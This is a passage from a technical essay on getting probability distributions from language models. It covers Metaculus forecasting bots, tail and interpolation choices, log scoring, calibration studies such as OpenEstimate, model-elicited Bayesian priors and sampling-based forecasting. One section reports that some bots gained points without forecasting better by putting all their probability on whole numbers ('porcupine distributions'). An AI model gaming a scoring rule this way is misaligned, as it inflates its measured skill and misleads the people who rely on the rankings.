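Metaculus advises bot makers to draw straight lines between the percentiles. For the airport, the line from 45 million (75%) to 55 million (95%) passes through 85% at 50 million, which leaves a 15% chance of higher traffic. But straight lines make the density change abruptly, in this case from 5% per million passengers just below 45 million to 2% just above. A smoother curve would put more of the probability near 45 million and less near 55 million. PCHIP, a popular method, joins the points with cubic curves that never slope downwards,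 and gives about a 12% chance of traffic above 50 million. The top open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament used PCHIP, and the description of another bot, *metaculus bot*, lists it as an improvement along with "tail spreading".

Tails are a bigger problem than interpolation, because the stated percentiles don't indicate how far the tails reach. Five quantiles from 5% to 95% leave a tenth of the probability in the tails, and six from 10% to 90% leave a fifth. (The 23 quantiles that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for ran from 1% to 99%, leaving only a fiftieth.)

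The choice of tail can greatly affect the score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, numeric questions use a log score where higher is better. A flat distribution over the range has a density of 1, and Metaculus adds 0.01 to every density to prevent extreme scores. The worst possible score against the flat distribution is −230, or 50 × ln 0.01, which implies that a numeric score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the density.

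Suppose the airport reports 58 million passengers, and three bots start from the same five percentiles but treat the top 5% differently:

| Treatment of values above 55 million | Density at 58 million | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 million becomes the maximum | 0.01 | −230 |
| 5% spread evenly from 55 to 80 million | 0.13 | −102 |
| Tail of a similar lognormal distribution | 0.32 | −58 |

The model may have given the same answer in all three cases. A bot that treats a round number like 55 million as a hard limit scores 172 points lower than one that uses a lognormal tail. If the airport had reported 41 million, all three bots would have scored around +55.

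The outcome cannot lie beyond a closed bound, so the CDF must be exactly 0 at a closed lower bound and 1 at a closed upper bound. If a bound is open, Metaculus requires at least a 0.1% probability beyond it. When the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen. With an open upper bound of 80 million, outcomes of 81 and 200 million would therefore get the same score, and the shape of the tail above the bound would not affect it.

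Closed bounds are awkward for quantities that could easily be exactly zero, such as a week's cases of a rare disease. As a Metaculus developer explains in *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, the system does not support placing probability on a single point of a continuous range. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of no cases has to put that probability into the bin just above zero. Even that is not fully possible on a standard continuous question, because no bin may hold more than 20%, so the remaining 10% has to go elsewhere. (The limit was 59% before the spring 2026 season.)

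There is also a minimum of 0.005% per bin. Over 200 bins this adds up to 1%, spread evenly across the range.

### When the answers contradict each other

A model can state percentiles in an impossible order, for example a 25th percentile of 42 million and a median of 40 million. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. The usual repair is to sort the values, and under the pinball loss this always helps. The loss at level *τ* can be written as

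$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\tau\,(y-q)+\max(q-y,\,0).$$

Take two levels *a* < *b* with crossed values $q_a>q_b$, and swap the values. The sum of the two maximum terms stays the same, because it doesn't depend on which value belongs to which level. The rest of the loss falls by

$$(b-a)(q_a-q_b),$$

whatever the outcome turns out to be. In the example, sorting reduces the combined loss by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Sorting only makes sense if the forecaster gave sensible values but matched them to the wrong quantile levels. When 1,147 people recruited online made forecasts in this format, some typed their five values in reverse order, which sorting would fix. Others typed values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, presumably because they thought they were drawing one. Sorting 10, 30, 50, 30 and 10 into 10, 10, 30, 30 and 50 makes the list valid, but the result has little to do with what the person believed.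 The same could happen with a confused model, so it helps to record how often answers needed repair.

Probabilities at fixed values can be inconsistent too, especially if each comes from a separate call. For example, a model might give a 25% chance of more than 45 million passengers and a 30% chance of more than 50 million. A simple repair is to replace both with their average, 27.5%, which lowers the total squared error whatever the traffic turns out to be. The repair also suits CRPS, which adds up squared errors over thresholds.

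A forecast can correctly give the same value at several percentiles. If a question asks how many nations have joined a treaty and the answer is almost certainly 12, a good forecaster gives 12 at all six levels, and the CDF has a vertical step at 12. In a bug report for its bot software, Metaculus describes a forecast that failed because a model had given 0% several times in a row and the code required strictly increasing percentiles. The bot that won in spring 2026 handles such cases by building its distributions from both percentiles and "spikes".

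### Bots against professional forecasters

Typical numeric questions in the spring 2026 tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in the US in April. Bots usually had an hour or two per question in the 2025 and 2026 tournaments. Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their track records, answered about a hundred of the same questions each season. They had two or three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

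Many of the bots were Metaculus' own, and these all used the same prompt with different models. They usually searched for news, made five forecasts and combined them. Metaculus' *forecasting-tools*, a software package for building bots, works similarly and has a separate method for numeric questions. An early version could only benchmark bots on binary (yes-or-no) questions, so builders who relied on it got no feedback on their numeric forecasts.

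Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. In the table, a negative score means the bots did worse, and the number of questions is in brackets.

| Season | All questions | Binary | Numeric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 (96) | −9.8 (48) | −8.7 (20) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 (93) | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) |
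| Spring 2026 | −1.25 (99) | −2.5 (63) | +3.5 (21) |

The first column also includes multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst in every season. The spring numeric score appears to leave out six questions whose outcomes could only be whole numbers. Judging by the other scores, the bots were still about 3 points ahead when those questions are included.

Metaculus gives no confidence intervals for the numeric scores because there are so few questions. As a rough estimate, if numeric scores vary as much from question to question as scores in general, the standard errors for the three seasons are about 12, 9 and 4 points. Only the bots' deficit in the second quarter of 2025 is then clearly more than chance, and their lead in spring 2026 could easily be luck. The improvement of 27 points between those two seasons is about 2.7 standard errors, so the bots probably got better at numeric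 questions relative to the professionals.

In the latest comparison, professionals led bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This figure averages all questions, so it doesn't show that bots matched professionals on the numeric ones. In spring, an overall score of −1.25 combined a lead of 3.5 points on numeric questions with a deficit of 5 on multiple choice, and the summer average could also hide differences in either direction.

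### What a gap of 23 points could mean

If the head-to-head scores for numeric questions use the same factor of 50, a score of −23.2 means the bot team's density at the outcome was typically 37% lower than the professionals', and the spring 2026 score means it was typically 7% higher.

These scores do not show whether the bots' distributions were too narrow, because accuracy and spread both affect the density at the outcome. Suppose first that the bots' central estimates were as good as the professionals', that errors followed a bell curve, and that the professionals were calibrated. If the bots' distributions needed to be *f* times as wide, their expected score would be lower by

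$$50\left[\frac{f^2-1}{2}-\ln f\right].$$

A gap of 23.2 points corresponds to an *f* of about 1.7, within the 1.3 to 1.9 range of widening factors for intervals on news questions. But perfectly calibrated bots could have had about the same gap if their errors were 1.6 times as large as the professionals', since 50 × ln 1.6 is about 23.5. Coverage or a PIT histogram would distinguish miscalibration from larger errors.

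The formula also shows that mild overprecision causes only a small loss. The loss is about 7 points at an *f* of 1.4, GPT-5.4's factor on the news questions, and 33 points at 1.9. A bot with good central estimates and slightly narrow distributions could therefore beat a calibrated but less accurate one.

Averaging makes overprecision even harder to detect. For numeric questions, Metaculus combines a team's forecasts by averaging the distributions, so disagreement between bots adds to the spread. If two bots give normal distributions centred on 36 million and 46 million, each with a standard deviation of 5 million, the average has a standard deviation of about 7.1 million. A team could therefore be well calibrated even if its individual bots are overprecise. The professionals' team benefits from averaging in the same way.

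A larger team can do worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer 2026, compared with −0.26 for the top ten, although these scores too cover all question types. Averaging in poor forecasts widens the distribution and moves probability away from the outcome.

### Wrong units and other errors

The tournament results leave out some of the bots' worst numeric forecasts. Suppose a question asks for a number of passengers in millions, with an upper bound of 80, and a model answers 40,000,000 instead of 40. All its percentiles are far above the bound. Metaculus' system rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so the bot gets no score for that question instead of a terrible one. If the bot is on the team, Metaculus averages the remaining members' forecasts.

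Metaculus acknowledges that this spares bots the penalty for their worst forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the prompt for its own bots did not mention the bounds, and some bots, particularly those using weaker models, forecast outside them. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle bounds better. The professionals' interface also prevents forecasts that bad, but a person who sees the bounds on the screen is less likely to attempt one. A user who asks a model for percentiles directly has no such filter and would have to check the answer against a plausible range themselves.

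Some bots have also gained points without forecasting better. On a continuous question with whole-number outcomes, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, a bot can place all its probability on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". If the range runs from 0 to 50, each of the 200 bins is 0.25 wide, so about one in four contains a whole number. Moving all the probability into those bins roughly quadruples the density at the outcome, which adds 50 × ln 4, or about 69 points. People who draw their forecasts on the website can't easily do this. Metaculus therefore converts such questions to a discrete format, in which each whole number is a separate outcome.

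Symmetric percentiles are harder to detect because they can pass automatic checks for correct order and negative values. Suppose a model forecasts measles cases with a 10th percentile of 20, a median of 200 and a 90th percentile of 380. This implies that cases are as likely to be below a tenth of the median as above 1.9 times the median, which is strange because measles spreads multiplicatively. With the same median, a 10th percentile of 50 and a 90th percentile of 800 would treat a fourfold fall and a fourfold rise as equally likely. A quick check for quantities like this is to compare the ratios between percentiles as well as the differences.

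## What do models report when asked for a best guess and a spread?

Someone who collects five quantiles still has to draw the curve between and beyond them. A mean and a standard deviation determine the whole curve once someone chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal or the lognormal, but much of the curve's shape then comes from that choice.

The format has two versions. In the first, a researcher chooses a distribution family and asks the model for its parameters. For an average, these might be the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. For a proportion, they might be α and β of a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. In the second version, the model names a family and gives a mean and standard deviation in ordinary units, and software calculates the parameters.

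One of the sample answers that Renda and colleagues put in their prompts is about the average annual revenue of small businesses. It gives a lognormal distribution with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150, in thousands of dollars. A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm is normal, so the software first needs the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the logarithm:

$$\sigma^2=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{150^2}{250^2}\right)\approx 0.307,\qquad \mu=\ln 250-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\approx 5.37.$$

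The median is then $e^{\mu}$, and the ends of the 90% interval are $e^{\mu\pm1.645\sigma}$. The same two numbers give a very different forecast if the family is normal:

| | Normal | Lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 250 | 214 |
| 90% interval | 3 to 497 | 86 to 534 |
| Chance of a value below zero | 4.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a value above 1,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 360 |

The two families gave nearly the same distribution for the airport, where the standard deviation was less than a fifth of the mean. Here the standard deviation is three fifths of the mean, and the normal distribution assigns a probability of about 5% to negative revenue.

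"Best guess" is also ambiguous. The prompt asks for the mean but describes it as the "most likely value", which is the mode, or peak, of the distribution. The two are equal in a normal distribution, but in the lognormal example above, the mode is about 158. If a model followed the description and gave 250 as the mode, with a standard deviation of 150, the matching lognormal would have a mean of about 331 and a 90% interval of 148 to 614. Software that treated the 250 as a mean would put both ends of the interval too low.

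### Parameters on the wrong scale

Statistical software usually describes a lognormal distribution by *μ* and *σ*, here 5.37 and 0.55. A model trained on a lot of code may answer with these numbers instead of dollar amounts, so the prompt has to warn against this. A program that reads 5.37 as thousands of dollars would put the average revenue at $5,370 instead of $250,000.

Partial mix-ups are harder to notice because the central estimate looks right. If a model gives a mean of 250 in ordinary units but a standard deviation of 0.55 on the log scale, the 90% interval is about 249 to 251. A model could also take the logarithms of the mean and standard deviation separately and answer 5.52 and 5.01. If a program uses these as *μ* and *σ*, the median is $250,000, but the 90% interval runs from $66 to about $950 million.

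The simplest safeguard is to convert the parameters back into an interval and check whether it is plausible. When Renda and colleagues ask a model for parameters directly, they have it propose at least three pairs, compute the 68% and 95% intervals for each, and compare them before choosing one.

### OpenEstimate

Renda and colleagues' benchmark, OpenEstimate, first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in April 2026. It has 178 questions: 43 about jobs listed on Glassdoor, 61 about companies in the PitchBook database and 74 about Americans in a government health survey. Most are about random subgroups defined by up to three attributes, for example the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. Such figures are rarely published, so a model has to estimate them.

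A subgroup qualified only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than one standard error. The second test is weak, because a subgroup with no real difference would pass it about a third of the time. Some of the "true" answers therefore probably contain noise that nobody could have predicted, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

Besides the model that misread units, Renda and colleagues tested five others, including GPT-4, o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since superseded them all. They compared the models' estimates with a simple statistical estimate from a few random members of the subgroup, such as five patients or five job postings. On average, most models' central estimates were no more accurate than the estimate from five members, and some were significantly worse.

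For o4-mini, Renda and colleagues also counted how often the model's estimate was closer to the truth. The last two columns show whether, given the same sample, it helps to start from the model's distribution instead of a nearly flat one.

| Subject | Model alone beats 5 members | Model alone beats 30 | Model plus 5 beats 5 alone | Model plus 30 beats 30 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 39.1% | 8.7% | 71.7% | 45.7% |
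| Companies | 60.0% | 38.3% | 71.7% | 56.7% |
| Health | 69.9% | 35.6% | 76.7% | 50.7% |

In the first two columns, the model wins when its error is smaller than the sample's average error. If sampling errors follow a bell curve, a second sample of the same size would win 57.5% of the time. Judged against that rate, o4-mini's estimates were as accurate as those from a sample of fewer than five job postings, about five companies or somewhat more than five patients.

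The accuracy implied by "worth five samples" also depends on how much individuals vary. The average of five people is typically off by about 0.36 standard deviations, or about 2.5 cm for men's heights. Five start-ups give a much poorer estimate of average funding, because one very large company can dominate the sample. A model could therefore beat a sample of five companies more easily than a sample of five job postings, even if it has no more information about companies.

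Combining the model's estimate with data clearly helps with five members, but with 30 the results are close to chance. Each subject has only 43 to 74 questions, so the standard errors are about 6 to 8 percentage points.

It may seem odd that overconfident distributions help at all. Suppose the model's estimate and the sample average are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Give the model a weight of *w* and the sample 1 − *w*. The variance of the combined error, relative to the sample's alone, is

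$$w^2+(1-w)^2,$$

which is below 1 for any weight between 0 and 1. A model that states half the standard deviation it should gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the variance still falls by 32%. Once there is more data, the same overconfidence can do harm. If the model's typical error is twice the sample's but it claims to be equally accurate, the combined variance is 25% higher than the sample's.

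### How well did the stated spreads match the errors?

To check calibration, Renda and colleagues divided each stated distribution into four equally probable parts, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. For every model, too many true values landed in the lowest part, so the models tended to overestimate. On the company questions, too many often landed in the highest part as well, a sign that the distributions were too narrow.

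In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. The best models needed up to two standard deviations to include 80% of the true values for jobs and health, and three for companies. To match a normal distribution at that level, their standard deviations would have to be up to 1.6 times as large for jobs and health, and about 2.3 times as large for companies. The intervals on the news questions needed widening by similar factors.

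The poor company results may be partly due to the use of normal distributions. Someone might reasonably think that a group of companies raised $10 million on average but possibly $50 million. A normal distribution centred on $10 million can't allow for $50 million without also giving a lot of probability to negative amounts.

Errors should at least tend to be larger when the stated spread is wider. This was true for the health questions, but not reliably for those about jobs and companies. Changing the temperature or the system prompt had little effect on accuracy or calibration, but the choice of format did affect calibration.

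### Priors from models and from experts

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared priors from models with those of six psychology researchers, who had described typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields for an earlier study. For the difference between two groups, most models gave priors centered around 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4's was centered around 0.5. Telling a model to act as an expert in one subfield or another had no noticeable effect.

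The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the researchers'. Several models gave "bathtub" distributions, which put most of the probability near the two extremes. A beta distribution takes this shape when both of its parameters are below 1. These distributions imply that typical correlations are extreme. That implication may have been unintended, and asking for percentiles would have made it easier to notice.

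Selby and colleagues also measured how confident the models were on 25 questions about proportions. A beta prior carries roughly the weight of α + β observations. For example, a prior with α = 5 and β = 15 has the weight of about 20 observations, with a mean of 25% and a 90% interval of about 11% to 42%. Llama models were generally cautious and GPT models more confident, while Mistral 7B sometimes gave an α of 1,000 or more. Confidence varied more between models than between subjects, although it should have been higher on some subjects than on others if it reflected knowledge.

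A third experiment measured how many observations a prior was worth. Language models described the typical daily temperature and rainfall in December for 25 cities, and Selby and colleagues counted how many days of weather records a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the prior did. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for estimating a standard deviation, so a prior can carry the weight of hundreds of observations and still predict worse than a model fitted to two.

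### Where does the standard deviation come from?

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression*, required models to justify their numbers. One task asked for priors on how sex, age and other factors affect the odds of heart disease, for comparison with data on 303 patients. ChatGPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus both suggested a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the logarithm of the odds ratio for being male.

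ChatGPT cited studies with odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5, whose logarithms are about 0.6 to 0.9. Claude started from men having twice the risk, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. Both models therefore gave evidence for the mean. The spread of 0.3 was a round number, which ChatGPT justified as covering its range with some margin and Claude described as moderate uncertainty.

The patient data pointed to a larger effect than Claude estimated, and Claude's reasoning may help to explain the difference. Doubling the risk is about the same as doubling the odds only when a disease is rare. If 25% of women and 50% of men in a group have the disease, the odds are 1 to 3 for women and 1 to 1 for men. The odds ratio is then 3 and its logarithm is 1.1, which is more than one standard deviation above Claude's mean.

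The models got the direction of every effect right, both for heart disease and for a second task about the strength of concrete. Each model gave two sets of priors, one moderately and one weakly informative, and put 60 to 65% confidence in the moderate set for heart disease. Riegler and colleagues found that the moderate priors often fitted the data worse. But the weak priors from ChatGPT and Gemini were needlessly vague, because they were centred on zero and so left out the direction of the effects.

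Newer models have the same difficulty with spreads. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression. The implied 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. Coverage of 100% is unremarkable with at most ten coefficients per regression, but 10% is very low.

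Much of the error arose because the models tended to describe a feature's effect without holding the other features fixed, as a regression coefficient does. For example, homes with more bedrooms usually cost more, but for a given floor area an extra bedroom may add little to the price. Zou and Liu could not fix this by changing the prompt.

### When do these priors improve predictions?

An earlier method prompts a model to answer as a domain expert. In its full form, the method combines the model's answers to many rephrasings of the prompt. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) report in *AutoElicit* that the method improved predictions when labelled data were scarce, including on a private dataset about urinary tract infections.

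Zou and Liu compared model-supplied priors with the best conventional methods and got mixed results. To rule out memorised data, they used New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have seen. With 20 sales, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8%, but the advantage was gone by 100 sales. On 18 other problems, its priors made little difference on eight, helped on six and hurt on four, by 9% to 57%.

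Rephrasing did not help in their tests because the errors were almost the same each time. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, so an analyst who treated the 20 as independent evidence would wrongly divide the standard deviation by about 4.5.

Zou and Liu recommend against treating a model's stated standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. One alternative they tested keeps the model's mean but uses the data to set its weight. In a test with random coefficients, this cut the harm from a badly wrong prior about fourfold. On three problems where the model's mean was useful, it reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5%.

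### Could priors from models make clinical trials smaller?

*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (Arai, Selby and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for these priors. It used data on side effects in 468 patients at 125 sites in a prostate cancer trial. Its statistical model gives each site its own rate of side effects and assumes these rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers. Llama 3.3 and MedGemma, a medical language model, supplied priors for the gamma distribution's two parameters. The baseline was a prior from earlier research.

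Arai and colleagues tested priors from language models using 12 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. They gave each combination an average log score on new patients, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Five combinations beat the baseline's −3.963, one tied and six did worse, which contradicts their claim that all the priors beat the baseline. The best scored −3.842, but the scores varied by about 0.3 to 0.7 between different splits of the data.

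Arai and colleagues also estimate that a prior from Llama could reduce the number of patients needed by 66. The Llama prior scored −4.093 with 80% of the training data, compared with −4.103 for the baseline with all of it. This difference of 0.01 means that the Llama prior gave the actual results about 1% more probability, but the scores varied by more than 0.1 between repetitions. They also didn't test the baseline with 80% of the data. The Llama prior scored −4.094 with all the data, so the last fifth of the patients made almost no difference to its score, and the same may have been true for the baseline.

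Even a clear result would not show that trials could be smaller. The data came only from the control arm, so the experiment did not estimate a treatment effect, which usually determines how many patients a trial needs.

### Turning a confidence score into a distribution

Some researchers ask for even less than a spread and build the distribution from a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, did this for questions from Metaculus about dates and quantities. The model's answer becomes the centre of a normal distribution, and its confidence *C* determines the standard deviation:

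$$\sigma=\sigma_{\max}(1-C)+\sigma_{\min}\,C.$$

For dates, the standard deviation can range from 1 to 30 days. If a model predicts 1 August with a confidence of 0.85, the standard deviation is 5.35 days and the 90% interval extends about 9 days either side. Even with a confidence of 0, the interval would extend only 49 days either side. That is far too narrow for a question like when a SpaceX Starship will reach orbit, where a forecaster could easily be off by a year.

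The results are worse for quantities because the standard deviation is always between 1 and 20, whatever the unit. A forecast of 40 million airport passengers would have a standard deviation of at most 20 million if the unit were millions, but at most 20 people if the unit were passengers. A forecast of three moon landings with a confidence of 0.65 has a 90% interval from about −10 to 16.

A separate problem with the scoring is that the target for the model's confidence depends on hindsight. Ordinary CRPS compares the forecast with the outcome, but Yuan and colleagues compare it with a second normal distribution, centred on the outcome. The width of this distribution depends on how much probability Metaculus users had given to what happened, so it is wide if the crowd was confident and wrong.

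This score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster's honest distribution is normal with standard deviation *s*, and the comparison distribution has a fixed standard deviation *g*. At each threshold, the expected squared difference is smallest when the forecast equals the average of the comparison CDFs over the possible outcomes. That average is a normal CDF with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{s^2+g^2}.$$

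If both are 10 days, the forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming 14 days.

The published results are weak evidence about current models. The models tested ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2-7B, and each answered between 4 and 26 date questions. Their confidence came from token probabilities because most could not state a usable confidence in words. A token probability measures how likely the model was to write a particular date, which is different from how likely that date is to be within a few days of the truth.

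A confidence score can help define a distribution if it refers to a definite range. If a model assigns an 85% probability to an event happening within 30 days of 1 August, and the distribution is normal and centred on that date, the standard deviation is about 21 days. The four-step method for experts uses the same kind of conversion.

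## What does the spread of repeated samples measure?

The five invented answers to the plain airport question (38, 40, 40, 41 and 43 million passengers) have a standard deviation of 1.6 million, while the stated distribution had one of 7.5 million. Both figures could be accurate, because they may describe different things. Repeated answers vary according to the model's token probabilities, which describe how a text might continue. These probabilities only sometimes also describe how next year's traffic might turn out.

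### From digits to a density

Suppose a model writes the airport's traffic as two digits and then always stops. The first digit is "3", "4" or "5", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the two digits gives the probability of each number:

| Number | First digit | Second digit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 39 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
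| 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 41 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 42 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

These are probabilities of six separate numbers, but traffic can take any value. The usual fix is to spread each number's probability evenly over the interval it begins, so that "40" covers everything from 40 up to 41. The density there is 0.30 per million passengers, and the CDF at 41 is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.60. If the model writes *n* decimal places, the intervals are $10^{-n}$ wide, and the density is

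$$f(x)=10^{n}\,P(\text{the digits of }x).$$

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues introduced this construction for language models in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). It can represent distributions of almost any shape, including the example's gap between 43 and 50, which a normal distribution could not represent.

The choice of interval matters when numbers have few digits. If a model rounds to the nearest million, "40" stands for 39.5 to 40.5 million, while someone who writes "about 40" may mean anything from 35 to 45. Requeima and colleagues acknowledge that the model's probability of writing "12" and stopping may differ from the probability it gives to values from 12 to 13, although the two matched well in their checks.

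Computing the whole distribution means scoring every number the model might output. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for whole numbers up to 100, including the probability of stopping after each one. Many models have different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so he added the probabilities of both forms. As a check, he also drew 5,000 samples from one small model. Its most probable number had a computed probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid samples.

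Sampling approximates the same distribution with some noise. The share of *N* samples at or below a value estimates the CDF there, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{N}}.$$

In the example, the model has a 30% chance of answering below 40, and 50 samples would estimate this with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Tails are harder to detect. The model has a 10% chance of answering 50, but five samples would include no 50s about 59% of the time. Using token probabilities, where they are available, avoids this sampling noise. In a study of how prices affect demand for nappies, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports nearly the same average from token probabilities as from sampled choices at a temperature of 1, but the samples varied much more.

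More samples only improve the estimate of the model's own distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* divides the error of repeated calls into sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, and a fixed gap between the model's distribution and the target. The gap was usually large. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, 10 of 11 models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions they were told to sample from.

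### Forecasting by continuing a series

Gruver and colleagues' method, LLMTime, treats forecasting as text completion. It rescales a series so that most values are short, drops the decimal points, and writes the numbers in order, separated by commas. The model continues the text, typically 20 times. The median of the samples at each step is the point forecast, and their quantiles give the intervals.

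Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime with GPT-3 and Llama-2 70B, both now old. On eight series from Darts, a forecasting library, LLMTime had better log scores and CRPS overall than conventional methods such as ARIMA, without any training on those series. One of the eight is a well-known record of monthly airline passengers, which the models may have memorised. But LLMTime also did well on data that could not have been in the models' training text.

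LLM Processes, the method of Requeima and colleagues, extended this to irregularly spaced data and to several variables at once. It keeps the original units and decimal points, marks the end of each number, and places the known data points nearest the target at the end of the prompt. They compared it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits smooth curves with uncertainty bands. With Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from 2023, LLM Processes had a better log score than the Gaussian process on 10 of 12 synthetic functions.

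The method can also use a text description of the data. When the prompt described the data as daily temperatures in Montreal, the model put about half of its probability below zero for January and moved that probability above zero for May. For monthly rainfall in San Diego, it reproduced the seasonal pattern, but its median stayed too close to the two data points in the prompt.

Samples of this kind might represent possible outcomes because of how base models are trained. A base model, which has not yet had the extra training that turns it into an assistant, learns by minimising the negative log probability of the next token. This is the log score, which is proper, so a model gets the best expected score by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. In a table of data, the continuation after the past values is the actual next value. Training may not get a model exactly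 to these probabilities, but it moves the spread of its samples towards the spread of actual outcomes.

*Direct Prompt* has the model write a whole forecast, with a value for every date, in a single structured reply. Like other newer methods, it doesn't score digits one by one. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) reports that this method produces accurate probabilistic forecasts with less computation, and that models tuned to follow instructions can use written context to improve them. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) reports that an improved version of Direct Prompt, which also constrains what the model can write, does significantly better than LLM Processes.

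### Possible outcomes and best guesses

A plain question about the airport is a different task. "My best estimate is" usually comes before someone's estimate, so a model that imitates text perfectly would reproduce the distribution of people's estimates. If everyone's best estimate were 40 million, the model would answer 40 million every time, however uncertain those people were. An assistant that reasons its way to a central figure behaves similarly.

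The law of total variance shows what such an ensemble leaves out. Let *Y* be next year's traffic and *R* the reasoning in one call, which implies some distribution for *Y*. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid R)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid R]\big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains within a typical call, and the second is how much the best guess varies between calls. If every call implies a standard deviation of 7.5 million and the guesses vary by 1.6 million, the total is

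$$\sqrt{7.5^2+1.6^2}\approx 7.7.$$

The repeated guesses show only the 1.6. A 90% interval based on it would run from about 37.8 to 43.0 million, but would contain the truth only 27% of the time if the mixture of the implied distributions is right. Getting the 7.7 requires a distribution from each call.

Continuing a series is different under the same formula because each sample is a possible outcome, so no uncertainty is left within a call and all of it appears between calls. A prompt could also leave some uncertainty in each place, for example by having each call imagine one scenario, such as a strike, and give the expected traffic in that case. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) uses the formula to break down the uncertainty of Bayesian predictions. For a given model, the total stays the same however it is divided. An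 ensemble of guesses captures only one part, and the size of that part depends on the wording of the prompt.

Token probabilities don't solve this problem when a model reasons before answering. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* notes that the reasoning may already have settled on a number. If the reasoning ends with "so about 40 million", the model will write "40" with near certainty, and the digit probabilities will reflect only its ability to copy its own conclusion. Measuring before the reasoning doesn't work either. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons by default, opened its reply with reasoning 99.97% of the time, which left almost no probability for a number in that position.

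Agreement between calls is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because all the calls use the same model and share its mistakes. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, repeatedly asked GPT-5 mini for figures such as the protein in 100 g of an ingredient. They measured the spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the answers from their median. A few extreme answers barely affect it, and multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Their system stops asking once it has five answers and this spread is at most 11% of the median.

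The five airport answers have a median of 40 million passengers and a median absolute deviation of 1 million, which gives a spread of 3.7%. They would pass at the first opportunity, even though the airport actually handled 58 million passengers.

Izzard and colleagues therefore use agreement only to decide which answers to check further. On 30 ingredients with carefully researched values, their "median-aggregated baseline" had a median error of 31.9% for nutrient amounts. Their full system, which adds web searches and checks that the nutrients add up, reduced it to 10.1%.

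The spread may help rank questions by difficulty, since samples tend to vary more when the model has not learned the answer. But a question with twice the spread does not necessarily have twice the error, and for some questions the samples cluster tightly around a wrong value.

### Temperature, truncation and tokenisation

Settings unrelated to the airport can change the spread several-fold. Here is the two-digit example again under different settings. Top-p sampling, in the last row, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of *p*.

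| Setting | Standard deviation, in millions | Chance of answering 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 3.2 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5, one token per digit | 1.8 | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5, one token per number | 2.5 | 5% |
| Temperature 2, one token per digit | 4.2 | 19% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 1.3 | 0% |

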